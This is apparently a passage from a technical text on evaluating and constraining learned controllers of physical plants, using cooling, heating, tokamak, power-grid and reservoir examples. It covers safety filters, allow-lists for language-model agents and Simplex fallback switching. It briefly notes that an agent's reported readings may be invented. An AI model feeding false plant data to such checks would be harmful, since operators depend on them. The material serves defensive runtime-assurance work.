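Trane and the building managers specified 59 limits on commands and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. Software can enforce the command limits before a command reaches the equipment, but whether a measurement stays within its limit depends on how the plant responds. Luo and colleagues show these results for one experiment, in which BCOOLER kept within the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the baseline did. Both controllers broke limits that were too tight, and the team revised those with Trane. Luo and colleagues conclude that the occupants were as comfortable as before. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than a non-inferiority test would provide, because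 the team set no margin and changed some of the limits during the study.

The reported savings also lack confidence intervals. Three months of daily alternation give about 45 pairs of days, which should be enough to detect a saving of this size unless the pairs vary widely. The figures are harder to interpret because BCOOLER retrained every day on all the data so far, so the 9% and 13% reflect a long series of models and the engineers' continuing repairs to them. In one of the experiments, the cumulative saving rose over time. Luo and colleagues suggest more training data, software fixes or autumn weather as reasons, but the trial cannot separate their effects.

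BCOOLER saved most when the weather was cool and the load was low. On hot days with a high load, the equipment ran near its maximum, which left little to optimise. This breakdown by Luo and colleagues suggests that a plant with a long, hot summer would save less, although they expect similar results all year because the trial fell between the warm and cool seasons and covered varied weather.

### How good was the baseline?

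Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant because Trane had tuned the baseline beforehand. They are probably right, but the average plant could get part of those savings from tuning alone. Some of BCOOLER's methods don't need a neural network. At one point a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the permitted 45°F. A technician could have recalibrated the sensor and given the baseline the same gain.

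*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated process with three controls in which a better-configured baseline matched the learned controller. A PID controller that adjusted one control and left the other two at neutral scored −291.56, where scores closer to zero are better. The best learned controller scored −204.92, but it had settled on constant values for the other two controls. When Gu and colleagues fixed those two controls at the same values and retuned the PID controller, it scored −203.46, so the learned controller's advantage came from its choice of the two constants.

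This was a simulation by a company that sells industrial AI, but the check is easy to copy. After a successful trial, a waterworks could write what the model does into the rule, perhaps as "fill the reservoir between two and five in the morning", and then repeat the comparison. If the new rule achieves most of the saving, the waterworks may not need the model, which is much harder to verify than a rule.

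### Savings that move next door

More field tests of learned controllers have followed. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports 20.9% energy savings from a learned heating controller in an occupied house in Indiana. Its overview of residential tests notes which ones measured their baseline and which only simulated it.

A measured baseline can still mislead if engineers meter too small a part of the plant. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) cites a review of 80 field papers on commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the new controller ran only part of a building, and none of the 46 explicitly corrected for heat flowing in from the rest. If the controller lets one room cool down, the neighbouring rooms lose heat to it, and their heating has to supply more heat.

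Khabbazi and Kircher simulated a building over five cold days, with the new controller running a quarter of the floor area. Heating that quarter cost $1.83 less, an apparent saving of 18%. The rest of the building cost $1.21 more, so the true saving was $0.62. When energy prices change slowly, the relative error is

$$e = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is how readily heat passes between the controlled room and its neighbours, and $\alpha_{10}$ how readily it passes between the controlled room and the outdoors. For a room with no outside walls, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the whole saving is fictitious.

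BCOOLER's objective counted only the energy used by the chiller plant. If BCOOLER supplied slightly warmer water than the baseline, the fans in the buildings might have had to move more air, and the objective would not have counted the extra electricity they used.

### A saving that disappeared on the real plant

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one on the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has two units that generate heat and electricity together, a gas boiler and heat storage. The learned controller trained in a simulator, and both then ran in the simulator and on the real plant.

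| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rule-based | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Real plant, 3 days: rule-based | Real plant, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply deviation (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean runtime per start (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

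In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18%, but it ran the generating units in much shorter stretches, which increases wear. On the real plant, it cost slightly more than the rule-based baseline, and the supply temperature fell short of its target by 3.5 K, compared with 1.1 K under the baseline. Only the CO₂ figure was still slightly better with the learned controller.

Lademann and colleagues calibrated the simulator on plant data, and over a two-day check it came within 6% of the measured electricity and 5% of the gas. But several calibrated parameters reached the edge of their permitted range, a sign that something in the model or the measurements was still wrong. The learned controller also had no forecasts of price or demand. In simulation and on the plant, it kept switching the storage between charging and discharging and left one generating unit idle. It also did not exploit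 the swings in electricity prices.

The three-day trial is weak evidence about cost, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that the learned controller is more expensive. The team set the same factory demand for both controllers but could not start them from the same storage temperatures. Even if we generously treat the trial as three independent pairs of days, $t$ is 4.30 and the confidence interval extends 2.5 standard deviations to either side of the mean. The difference of 0.3 ct/kWh would differ significantly from zero only if the daily differences had a standard deviation below 0.12 ct/kWh. If their standard deviation is 0.8 ct/kWh or more, the trial doesn't even rule out the full saving of 1.6 ct/kWh that the simulation predicted.

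The 2.4 K increase in supply deviation is more worrying. It could be distinguished from day-to-day variation if the daily differences had a standard deviation below about 1 K. With a margin of, say, 1 K, the learned controller would fail a non-inferiority test whatever the standard deviation, because the mean increase already exceeds the margin. Three days cannot show how the controller would perform over a year, but an operator would still have good reason to withhold authority from it on this result.

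*Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) contains data from the plant's experiments with the learned controller and two other advanced controllers, so engineers can examine some of the spread themselves.

### Two windows in one discharge

Some processes are too short to compare controllers on alternating days. A tokamak holds a hot plasma in a magnetic field, and a discharge on the EXL-50U in China lasts about a second or less. The plasma is vertically unstable, so any displacement grows unless a controller keeps adjusting the voltage on a coil. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two controllers within the same discharge. The usual PID controller was in control from 450 to 550 milliseconds, and the learned one from 550 to 650.

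Comparing the two controllers in separate windows of the same discharge removes the differences between discharges, which can be large. In seven discharges, both controllers typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 mm of its target on average, and the learned controller used less voltage in all seven. If there were no real difference between the windows, the chance of that result would be 1 in 128.

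The learned controller used less voltage than the PID controller, but it always ran in the later window. The plasma may need less voltage by then, or it may benefit from the PID controller having just steadied it. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a simultaneous A/B test. Reversing the order in half the discharges would show whether the controller caused the difference. If that is too risky, engineers could check whether the voltage also drops at 550 milliseconds in discharges where the PID controller ran through both windows. Simulation offers some evidence that the controller is the cause, since the learned controller also used less voltage than PID under identical conditions (24 V against 36 V on one test discharge).

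The choice of time window also matters. In one of the seven discharges, the learned controller controlled the plasma until 750 milliseconds. During the last 100 milliseconds, the plasma current was falling, the plasma drifted away from its target and the oscillation grew. The seven-discharge comparison leaves out this period, but an operator would want it included because a controller has to work throughout the discharge. The omitted data don't show that PID would have done better.

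### What an average leaves out

Suppose the reservoir model really saves €2.40 per 1,000 m³, or about €3,150 a year at 3,600 m³ a day. Suppose it also lets the reservoir run dry on a weekday morning once in twenty years, at a cost to the town of €200,000. The expected loss is then €10,000 a year, about three times the saving. In a trial of 20 pairs of days, the model is in control for 20 days and the chance of seeing the failure is about 0.3%, so nearly every such trial would show a saving of 8% and no incidents.

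A longer trial improves the estimate of the saving much faster than it improves the evidence on failures. Each of the cooling plants could have had about 45 days under a learned controller. Even if none of those days had a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, by the rule of three, would be one day in 15.

An average score can also mix two kinds of behaviour. Gu and colleagues trained each of their learning algorithms 50 times from scratch. With two of the three algorithms, the trained controllers either solved the task or failed badly, with little in between, so the average describes neither group. When an operator retrains a model, a trial of one trained version therefore gives little evidence of whether the next will fail badly.

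Engineers can learn more from a trial by recording how close the plant came to its limits. The lowest reservoir level of each day is more informative than a count of overflows and empty reservoirs, since near misses are usually more common than failures. Engineers should also report the worst days separately. The supply deviation of 3.5 K in Darmstadt could be a steady shortfall that production tolerates or a few deep drops that stop it. But some failures are not preceded by near misses. If a level sensor sticks at 3.0 m after months of normal daily minimums, the model may leave the pump off until the reservoir is empty.

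## Limiting what the learned controller may command

A model that performed well in a waterworks trial may still issue rare bad commands that the trial was too short to reveal. Engineers can penalise such commands in training, but a penalty only makes them less likely. They can also have software check each command before the equipment receives it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a cooling controller whose software corrected the model's commands. This controller had far fewer temperature violations than controllers trained with penalties, and still saved substantial power. However, it had first been trained to imitate existing control, so the correction may not fully explain these results.

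### Bounds, setpoints and small corrections

The simplest limit is a fixed range. At the reservoir, software would replace the model's proposed pump rate $q_m$ with

$$q = \min(400,\ \max(0,\ q_m))$$

so that a proposal of 450 m³/h becomes 400. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this clamping. A rate limit does the same for the change from one command to the next. BCOOLER, the learned cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested, had both. At one plant it could set a chiller's water temperature only between 40 and 52°F, and could move it only in steps of a fixed size. Another rule stopped the chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours.

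An engineer can verify such limits by reading them, but a fixed range does not change with the state of the plant. When the reservoir is near 1.0 m and the town draws 300 m³/h, the pump must deliver at least 300 m³/h. When the level is near 4.5 m and night-time demand is 50 m³/h, it may deliver at most 50 m³/h. No single range satisfies both conditions, so fixed bounds can protect the pump but not the water level. A rate limit can even do harm. If the pump rate may rise by only 50 m³/h per decision, the pump takes 25 minutes to go from 50 to 300 m³/h, and at peak demand the level falls by 12.5 cm in that time.

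The level is safer if the model adjusts only the setpoints of a trusted controller. For example, the baseline rule could control the pump while the model chooses a start level between 2.0 and 3.0 m and a stop level between 3.5 and 4.2 m. Whatever the model sends, the rule then commands the pump to start below 2.0 m and stop above 4.2 m. Even with a five-minute wait for the next decision and ten minutes for the pump to start, the level stays between 1.85 and 4.26 m. The model can still schedule most of the filling at night.

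Phaidra (2026) describes a learned agent that sends setpoints to the units that distribute coolant in data centres. The company, which sells such controllers, claims that temperature overshoots were 75 to 80% smaller than under well-tuned PID control. The arrangement is sensible because the units keep their own control loops.

The model can also add a bounded correction to the baseline's command, an arrangement called residual control. If the baseline commands $q_b$ and the model proposes a correction $r$, the pump receives

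$$q = q_b + \min(\Delta,\ \max(-\Delta,\ r))$$

clamped to the pump's range. The bound $\Delta$ should be small enough that the baseline can always overcome the correction. Below 2.5 m the reservoir rule pumps 400 m³/h, which is 100 more than peak demand. Once the level reaches 4.0 m it pumps nothing, which is 50 less than the lowest demand. With $\Delta = 50$, the model can slow the refilling of a low reservoir but can't reverse it, and it can't make a full one overflow. The price is that the model has little influence. An extra 50 m³/h over a six-hour night stores 300 m³, or 60 cm, far less than a model with full authority could store.

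Engineers can limit the model's overall risk instead of limiting each correction. For water supply, *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) limits the learned controller's safety risk relative to that of a traditional controller designed to keep the water level safe, with a preset parameter determining how strict the limit is. The model has more freedom when its risk is well below the limit, but the limit is only as reliable as the traditional controller it is based on.

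### Discarding commands with uncertain effects

To enforce a limit on a measurement, such as a water temperature, software has to predict what each command will do. BCOOLER does this with ten neural networks of identical design. They start from different random weights and see the training data in a different order. For each candidate command, every network predicts the highest value that the measurement will reach in the next 15 minutes. If $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $u$ the upper limit, the command stays in consideration only if

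$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so the software adds one standard deviation to the average prediction. Suppose the upper limit is 45°F. A command with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F passes, since the sum is 44.7°F. Another command has a lower average, 44.0°F, but the networks disagree more about it. Its standard deviation is 1.3°F, so the sum is 45.3°F and the software discards it. For a lower limit, the software subtracts the standard deviation instead.

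The margin gives less protection than it seems to. A command that just passes with $\alpha = 1$ will break the limit 16% of the time, even if the errors follow a normal distribution and $\sigma$ measures them correctly. With $\alpha = 2$, it would be about 2%. BCOOLER also picks from many candidates the one with the lowest predicted energy use, and the lowest predictions are likely to include some that are too optimistic.

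A worse problem is that $\sigma$ measures only how much the networks disagree, and they can all be wrong in the same way. The first versions of BCOOLER's model often ignored the commands and predicted everything from the state of the plant. The predictions were accurate anyway, because the training data came from a fixed rule whose commands hardly varied. But such a model predicts the same temperature for a safe command and a dangerous one. Ten networks trained on the same data would probably agree on that prediction, so the margin would stay small.

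The team found the fault by changing one command in the model's input, such as moving a chiller setpoint by half a degree, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They turned a few dozen such relationships into a test and relied largely on it to decide whether to put a new model into service. They fixed the fault by cutting the number of inputs and training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though the old rule had produced about ten times as much. A waterworks that uses predictions to filter commands should run the same kind of test, because ordinary prediction error won't reveal the problem.

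### Google's data-centre cooling system

BCOOLER grew out of work on Google's data centres, where DeepMind and Google built a model in 2016 that recommended cooling settings. Operators applied them by hand and found this too laborious. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that a successor was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible commands and sent back the best ones.

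Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two limit commands. The software discards low-confidence commands, and two layers of checks verify the rest. Three detect trouble or respond to it: continuous monitoring for violations of safety limits, constant communication between the cloud and the plant, and automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation. The other three concern leaving AI control: a backup of conventional rules, a smooth transfer that prevents sudden changes, and a human override that takes precedence over any AI command.

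The first layer compares each command with a list of limits that the data-centre operators have defined. In the second layer, the local control system checks the command again on arrival against its own limits. A fault in the cloud software or a garbled message therefore can't push the plant past the local limits. The second layer helps less if someone copied a wrong limit into both lists.

Google also kept the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this reduced energy savings but don't say by how much. The savings they report rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, which they attribute to more training data. These figures are relative to the plants' historical performance, so changes in the plants may account for part of the improvement. Google planned to widen the operating range as the technology matured.

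Public sources don't make clear whether Google did so, or how the system has performed since. Luo and colleagues, several of them at Google or DeepMind, later adapted the algorithm for commercial buildings, with the savings described above. Most later writing cites an older figure, the 40% cut in cooling energy that Google reported for the recommendation system in 2016. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still calls it the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures are not always comparable. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics have faulted the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It also cites savings of 14 to 21% from a more recent learned controller in a production data centre.

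### Sending the nearest safe command

Discarding bad candidates works when the model proposes many commands. If it proposes only one and that one is unsafe, a safety filter has to replace it, ideally with the nearest safe command. The filter also has to act before the plant reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, where no command can prevent the crash even though the car hasn't hit anything yet.

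A common method uses a barrier function $h(x)$, which measures how far the plant state $x$ is from a limit. It is positive inside the limit, zero on it and negative beyond it. At every step, the filter requires

$$h(\text{next}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{now}), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

so the plant may use up at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its remaining margin. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the short proof that this is enough. If the condition holds at every step, the margin after $k$ steps is at least $(1-\gamma)^k$ times the initial margin, and that can't be negative if the initial margin wasn't.

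For the reservoir's lower limit, let $h$ be the level minus 1.0 m. Assume for now that the pump is already running and that its flow changes at once. In one step, $h$ changes by $(q_p - q_d)/6000$, so the condition becomes

$$h + \frac{q_p - q_d}{6000} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_p \ge q_d - 6000\,\gamma\,h$$

At a level of 1.25 m, $h$ is 0.25. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a demand of 300 m³/h, the pump must deliver at least $300 - 6000 \times 0.1 \times 0.25 = 150$ m³/h. If the model's command is 220, the filter passes it unchanged. If the command is 50, the filter sends 150 instead, and the level falls by 2.5 cm to 1.225 m. The minimum rises to 165 at the next step and 178.5 at the one after, and it approaches 300 as the level approaches 1.0 m.

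The choice of $\gamma$ determines how early the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the range from a permissive check at 1 to early, gradual intervention near 0. At a demand of 300 m³/h, the minimum pump rates are:

| Level (m) | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 225 | 150 | 0 |
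| 1.10 | 270 | 240 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

When there are several commands and limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step. Among the commands that meet every condition, it looks for the one with the smallest squared distance from the proposal. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that this problem may be non-convex, which can make it too slow to solve in real time.

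The proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses its commands, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to verify the filter again when they change the controller it guards. This is a large advantage over testing the model itself when the model retrains every day, as BCOOLER did.

### Checking for a way back

The calculation assumed that the pump responds at once, but a stopped pump takes ten minutes to start. With $\gamma = 1$, the filter lets the model stop the pump at 1.05 m. Five minutes later the level is 1.00 m and the filter commands 300 m³/h, but the level falls to 0.90 m before any water arrives. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the model can stop the pump only at 1.50 m or above, and the level is still at least 1.35 m when the restarted pump delivers water. The barrier condition fails while the pump is starting, and the reservoir stays safe only because the early intervention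 happened to leave enough room. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions "high-order" barrier functions for cases like this, in which a command doesn't affect the limited quantity within one step.

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that passes a learned controller's command only if it can find a plan that starts with that command, stays within every limit and ends in a region known to be safe. If the filter finds no such plan, it continues with the last one it found.

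At the reservoir, the plan could be to carry out the model's command for five minutes and then run the pump at 400 m³/h until the level reaches 1.5 m. Suppose the model commands the pump to stop during peak demand, when the level is 1.20 m. The level would fall to 1.15 m, then to 1.05 m while the pump restarts, and then rise again, so the filter passes the command. If the level were 1.14 m, the same plan would take it down to 0.99 m, so the filter would reject the command and keep the pump running. Refilling from 1.05 m takes 27 steps because the pump delivers only 100 m³/h more than the town draws, so the filter has to predict the level about two and a half hours ahead.

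### Choosing from a list of commands

A language-model agent might issue commands such as "start pump" rather than a number. There is no nearest safe command to fall back on, because opening one breaker is not a slightly different version of opening another. Engineers can instead write an allow-list, which names every command the agent may issue, and attach preconditions that the plant has to meet at that moment. An invented list for the reservoir:

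| Command | Permitted value | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Start pump | none | Level below 4.2 m |
| Stop pump | none | Level above 1.5 m, and pump has run for 30 minutes |
| Set pump rate | 100 to 400 m³/h | Pump running, and the rate meets the barrier condition |
| Call operator | Text message | None |

The checking program should accept the agent's output only if it exactly matches an entry on the list. It should read the level from the sensor, since the figure in the agent's text may be old or invented. It should take this reading immediately before carrying out the command, because the plant may have changed while the agent was generating its answer.

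An allow-list can block harmful commands but can't issue a necessary command that the agent omits. If the reservoir is running low and the agent never issues "start pump", the allow-list has nothing to block and the town runs out of water. An agent with an allow-list therefore still needs a backup controller that acts when the agent fails to.

### A shield for a simulated power grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a restricted list of commands together with a one-step prediction. A neural network chooses a grid command. According to an appendix, it can only do nothing or disconnect a single line. A program called a shield then simulates the next step and vetoes the command if the loading of any line would exceed the limit. Loading is a line's power flow as a share of what it can carry without overheating.

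The network trained on a small simulated grid. In one test, Malik forced a line to disconnect and ran 20 episodes of up to 200 steps. In another, the controllers ran on a larger, 118-node grid without retraining. In the "hierarchical" version, the network picks a broad goal for the layout of the grid, and a lower layer carries it out.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
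|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line outage | Plain network | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line outage | Plain network with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line outage | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Plain network | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

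After the line outage, the plain network survived three times as long with the shield as without it. The lines still exceeded their limits, with an average peak loading of 1.14, probably because the outage left no permitted command that would have relieved the overload. The hierarchical version did much better and needed only one veto every four episodes, so most of its success came from proposing better commands.

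The large-grid test is an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. The plain network survived every step with a peak loading of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full system, although Malik concludes from the experiments that plain networks are insufficient for safety-critical grid control. The small difference in loading means little without a measure of spread, and if anything the large grid was too easy to show how much the shield contributes.

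The descriptions of the shield also conflict. In the main text, the limit is 1.0 and the shield replaces a vetoed command with a similar safe one. In the appendix, the limit is 0.98 and the shield takes no action in place of a vetoed command. "Shield only" sometimes means a learned network with a shield and sometimes random commands with a shield. All of the work ran in simulation, and the shield could use the simulator to make its predictions. Malik notes that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator.

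### Where limits fail

Limits that are each sensible can be unsafe in combination. Under the reservoir's allow-list, the agent may start the pump at any level below 4.2 m but must then wait 30 minutes before stopping it, to reduce wear. If the agent starts the pump at 4.19 m on a quiet night and leaves it at 400 m³/h, the level reaches about 4.52 m before the agent may stop the pump, and the reservoir overflows. Reviewing each rule separately would not reveal this, so engineers have to test the whole list against the worst sequence of commands it allows.

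Limits can also conflict, leaving no command that meets them all. Suppose the reservoir has the barrier filter and a rate limit of 50 m³/h per decision, and the pump is delivering 50 m³/h. At 1.25 m the filter requires 150 m³/h, but the rate limit allows at most 100. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes more generally that two constraints can each be satisfiable alone but not together. BCOOLER's limits sometimes conflicted in this way and left no candidate. Luo and colleagues narrowed down which limits conflicted and worked with the equipment supplier to fix them.

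For simple plants, engineers can rule out such conflicts beforehand. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) derives conditions under which a command that satisfies all the constraints always exists. As long as the reservoir's level is within its limits, the lower limit never requires more than 300 m³/h and the upper limit always permits at least 50 m³/h. For any given level and demand, the permitted maximum is also well above the required minimum. The two level limits are therefore compatible, and the conflicts come from the rate limit.

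Sometimes no available command is safe. If a main bursts at peak demand and the outflow rises to 900 m³/h, the filter requires an inflow of 750 m³/h at a water level of 1.25 m, but the pump can deliver only 400. Engineers have to decide in advance what the software does then. If it only reports an error, the pump may continue with its last command. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mechanism that softens the limits and steers the plant back towards them, which here would presumably mean pumping at 400 m³/h. BCOOLER returned control to the conventional controller, which helps only if that controller can improve the situation.

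Every filter that predicts also depends on its model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system departs significantly from the model. If each step uses up $\varepsilon$ more margin than the filter expects, the condition that the plant actually meets is $h(\text{next}) \ge (1-\gamma)h(\text{now}) - \varepsilon$, and the margin can settle at

$$h = -\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

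Suppose wear has reduced the pump's output to 90% of what the software commands. At peak demand, the level can settle 5.6 cm below the limit with $\gamma = 0.1$, compared with 0.6 cm with $\gamma = 1$. A small $\gamma$ makes the filter intervene early, but it also makes the filter slow to correct its own errors.

If engineers know a bound $\varepsilon$ on the error, they can tighten the original condition by adding $\varepsilon$ to its right-hand side. The worn pump falls short by at most 40 m³/h, so the minimum at 1.25 m rises from 150 to 190 m³/h. This protects against worn pumps, but not against the burst main if the filter assumes that demand never exceeds 300 m³/h.

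Larger margins reduce the model's savings. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the filter intervenes at peak demand as soon as the level is below 1.5 m, so the model can't freely use the lowest half metre of permitted water. That half metre holds 250 m³, or 7% of a day's consumption, and the model might have moved the pumping of that water to cheaper hours. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when a command would take the plant out of the largest region in which it can stay safe. Such a filter blocks no safe command and so doesn't reduce performance, but building it requires exact knowledge of that region. Barrier filters intervene more smoothly than an abrupt override, but according to *Safety with Agency* (2025) they generally work with a smaller region.

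Predictive filters lose performance in a different way, by rejecting plans that may be safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon et al., 2026) shows that such filters often test whether a backup manoeuvre would succeed, rather than whether the model's own plan is safe. Suppose the backup at the reservoir is a diesel pump that takes half an hour to start. With the water at 1.2 m and demand at its peak, the model proposes holding the level steady with the main pump, which is safe as long as that pump works. The filter rejects the proposal because, if the main pump failed, the level would fall by 30 cm before the diesel pump delivered any water. Whether the rejection is needless depends on how likely the main pump is to fail.

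*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) observes that the usual barrier filter minimises the current correction without considering later ones. If the model keeps proposing 50 m³/h during the morning peak, the filter raises the command slightly at every step while the level creeps towards the limit. One larger correction before the peak, when electricity is cheaper, might have made these later corrections unnecessary.

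Engineers can find limits that are too tight by checking them against the baseline controller's commands. Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the conventional controller and found several occasions on which the conventional controller had issued commands that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. They then worked with the supplier to relax those limits. A waterworks could run the same comparison on its shadow log before the model has any authority. A limit that would block commands the plant has carried out safely for years is probably too strict, unless the conditions it guards against didn't occur in those years.

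## Switching to a verified fallback controller

A safety filter corrects individual commands and leaves the model in control. This is not enough when the model stops responding, when it repeatedly outputs unsafe commands, or when the filter finds no permitted command. A fallback controller then has to take over while it can still keep the plant within its limits.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose in the 1990s. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) describe its classical form in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. The learned controller, which they call the advanced controller, normally controls the plant and does not have to be verified. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance. The baseline controller performs less well but keeps the plant safe, and the decision module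 switches to it if the plant could otherwise leave its safe region before the next check.

### Why the limit is too late

The recoverable region consists of the plant states from which the baseline can still keep every limit. It is smaller than the set of states within the limits, because equipment takes time to respond. Hobbs and colleagues, whose speeding car near a wall had already left this region, also derive its boundary. At distance $d$ from an obstacle, a vehicle that can brake with a deceleration of at most $a$ can still stop in time as long as its speed satisfies

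$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}$$

At 100 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² therefore has to start braking about 125 metres before the wall.

The decision module therefore has to look at least one check ahead. Following a rule that Phan and colleagues set out, it leaves the learned controller in charge only if two conditions hold:

1. Every state that the plant could reach before the next check is within the limits.
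2. Every state that it could reach at the next check is in the recoverable region.

The rule assumes the learned controller may issue any command in the meantime, so the result doesn't depend on how good the model is. Statistical alarms about the model can also trigger a fallback, but the Simplex switch needs only the state of the plant.

For the reservoir, the worst command at peak demand is to keep the pump off, which lowers the level by $r = 0.6$ metres an hour. Up to five minutes pass before the next check, and the pump then takes ten minutes to start. If the level sensor can be wrong by $e = 0.05$ m, the decision module has to switch at

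$$h_{\text{switch}} = h_{\min} + r\,(t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{start}}) + e = 1.00 + 0.6 \cdot \frac{15}{60} + 0.05 = 1.20\ \text{m.}$$

In the worst case, the sensor reads 5 cm too high and the first reading is only just above 1.20 m:

| Time | Reading (m) | True level (m) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | just above 1.20 | 1.15 | The model keeps control and leaves the pump off |
| 07:05 | 1.15 | 1.10 | The decision module switches, and the baseline starts the pump |
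| 07:15 | 1.05 | 1.00 | The pump begins to deliver 400 m³/h |
| 08:15 | 1.25 | 1.20 | The level has risen by 20 cm |

The last row matters as much as the others. The baseline can raise the level because its pump delivers 100 m³/h more than the town draws. If a worn pump delivered only 280 m³/h, the level would keep falling by 4 cm an hour, and switching at 1.20 m would only delay the violation.

Half of this margin comes from the pump's starting time, so checking every minute instead of every five would lower the switching level only to 1.16 m. The upper limit needs a switching level too. With the pump at 400 m³/h and a night-time demand of 50 m³/h, the level rises by about 6 cm between checks. If the pump stops at once, the decision module has to switch at 4.39 m to stay below 4.5 m.

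### Computing the region

This was easy with one level and one pump. For plants with more variables, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, which is similar to a measure of energy. It is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and decreases whenever the baseline is in control. So if the function starts below a certain value, it stays below that value as long as the baseline is in control.

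Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring, with displacement $x_1$ and speed $x_2$. Both have to stay between −1 and 1. Under the baseline, the displacement changes at the rate $x_2$ and the speed at the rate $-x_1 - x_2$. Their function is

$$V = 1.2\,x_1^2 + 0.2\,x_1x_2 + 1.1\,x_2^2$$

Differentiating it and inserting the two rates gives

$$\dot V = -0.2\,x_1^2 - 2\,x_2^2$$

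which is negative unless the weight is at rest in the middle. The states with $V \le 1$ form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square, so the baseline keeps the weight safe from anywhere in the ellipse. But the ellipse covers only 69% of the square. The baseline could also recover from some of the states outside it, and there the decision module would switch unnecessarily. The region is safe but conservative.

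Reachability analysis can produce a larger region. Software takes a small cell of starting states and computes every state the plant could pass through under the baseline, allowing for all expected disturbances. The cell belongs to the recoverable region if all these states are within the limits and the plant ends up somewhere already known to be safe. Engineers can also work backwards from the forbidden states. In both directions, the sets of states bend and stretch over time, and the software has to enclose them in simpler shapes. Each enclosure includes some states the plant can't reach, and these extra states accumulate.

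The bigger problem is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable is divided into 100 intervals, a plant with two variables has 10,000 cells and one with ten has $10^{20}$. A regional power grid can have hundreds of variables. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) split cells only where necessary, but still needed about 100 minutes on a laptop for one controller of a mobile robot whose state had two variables.

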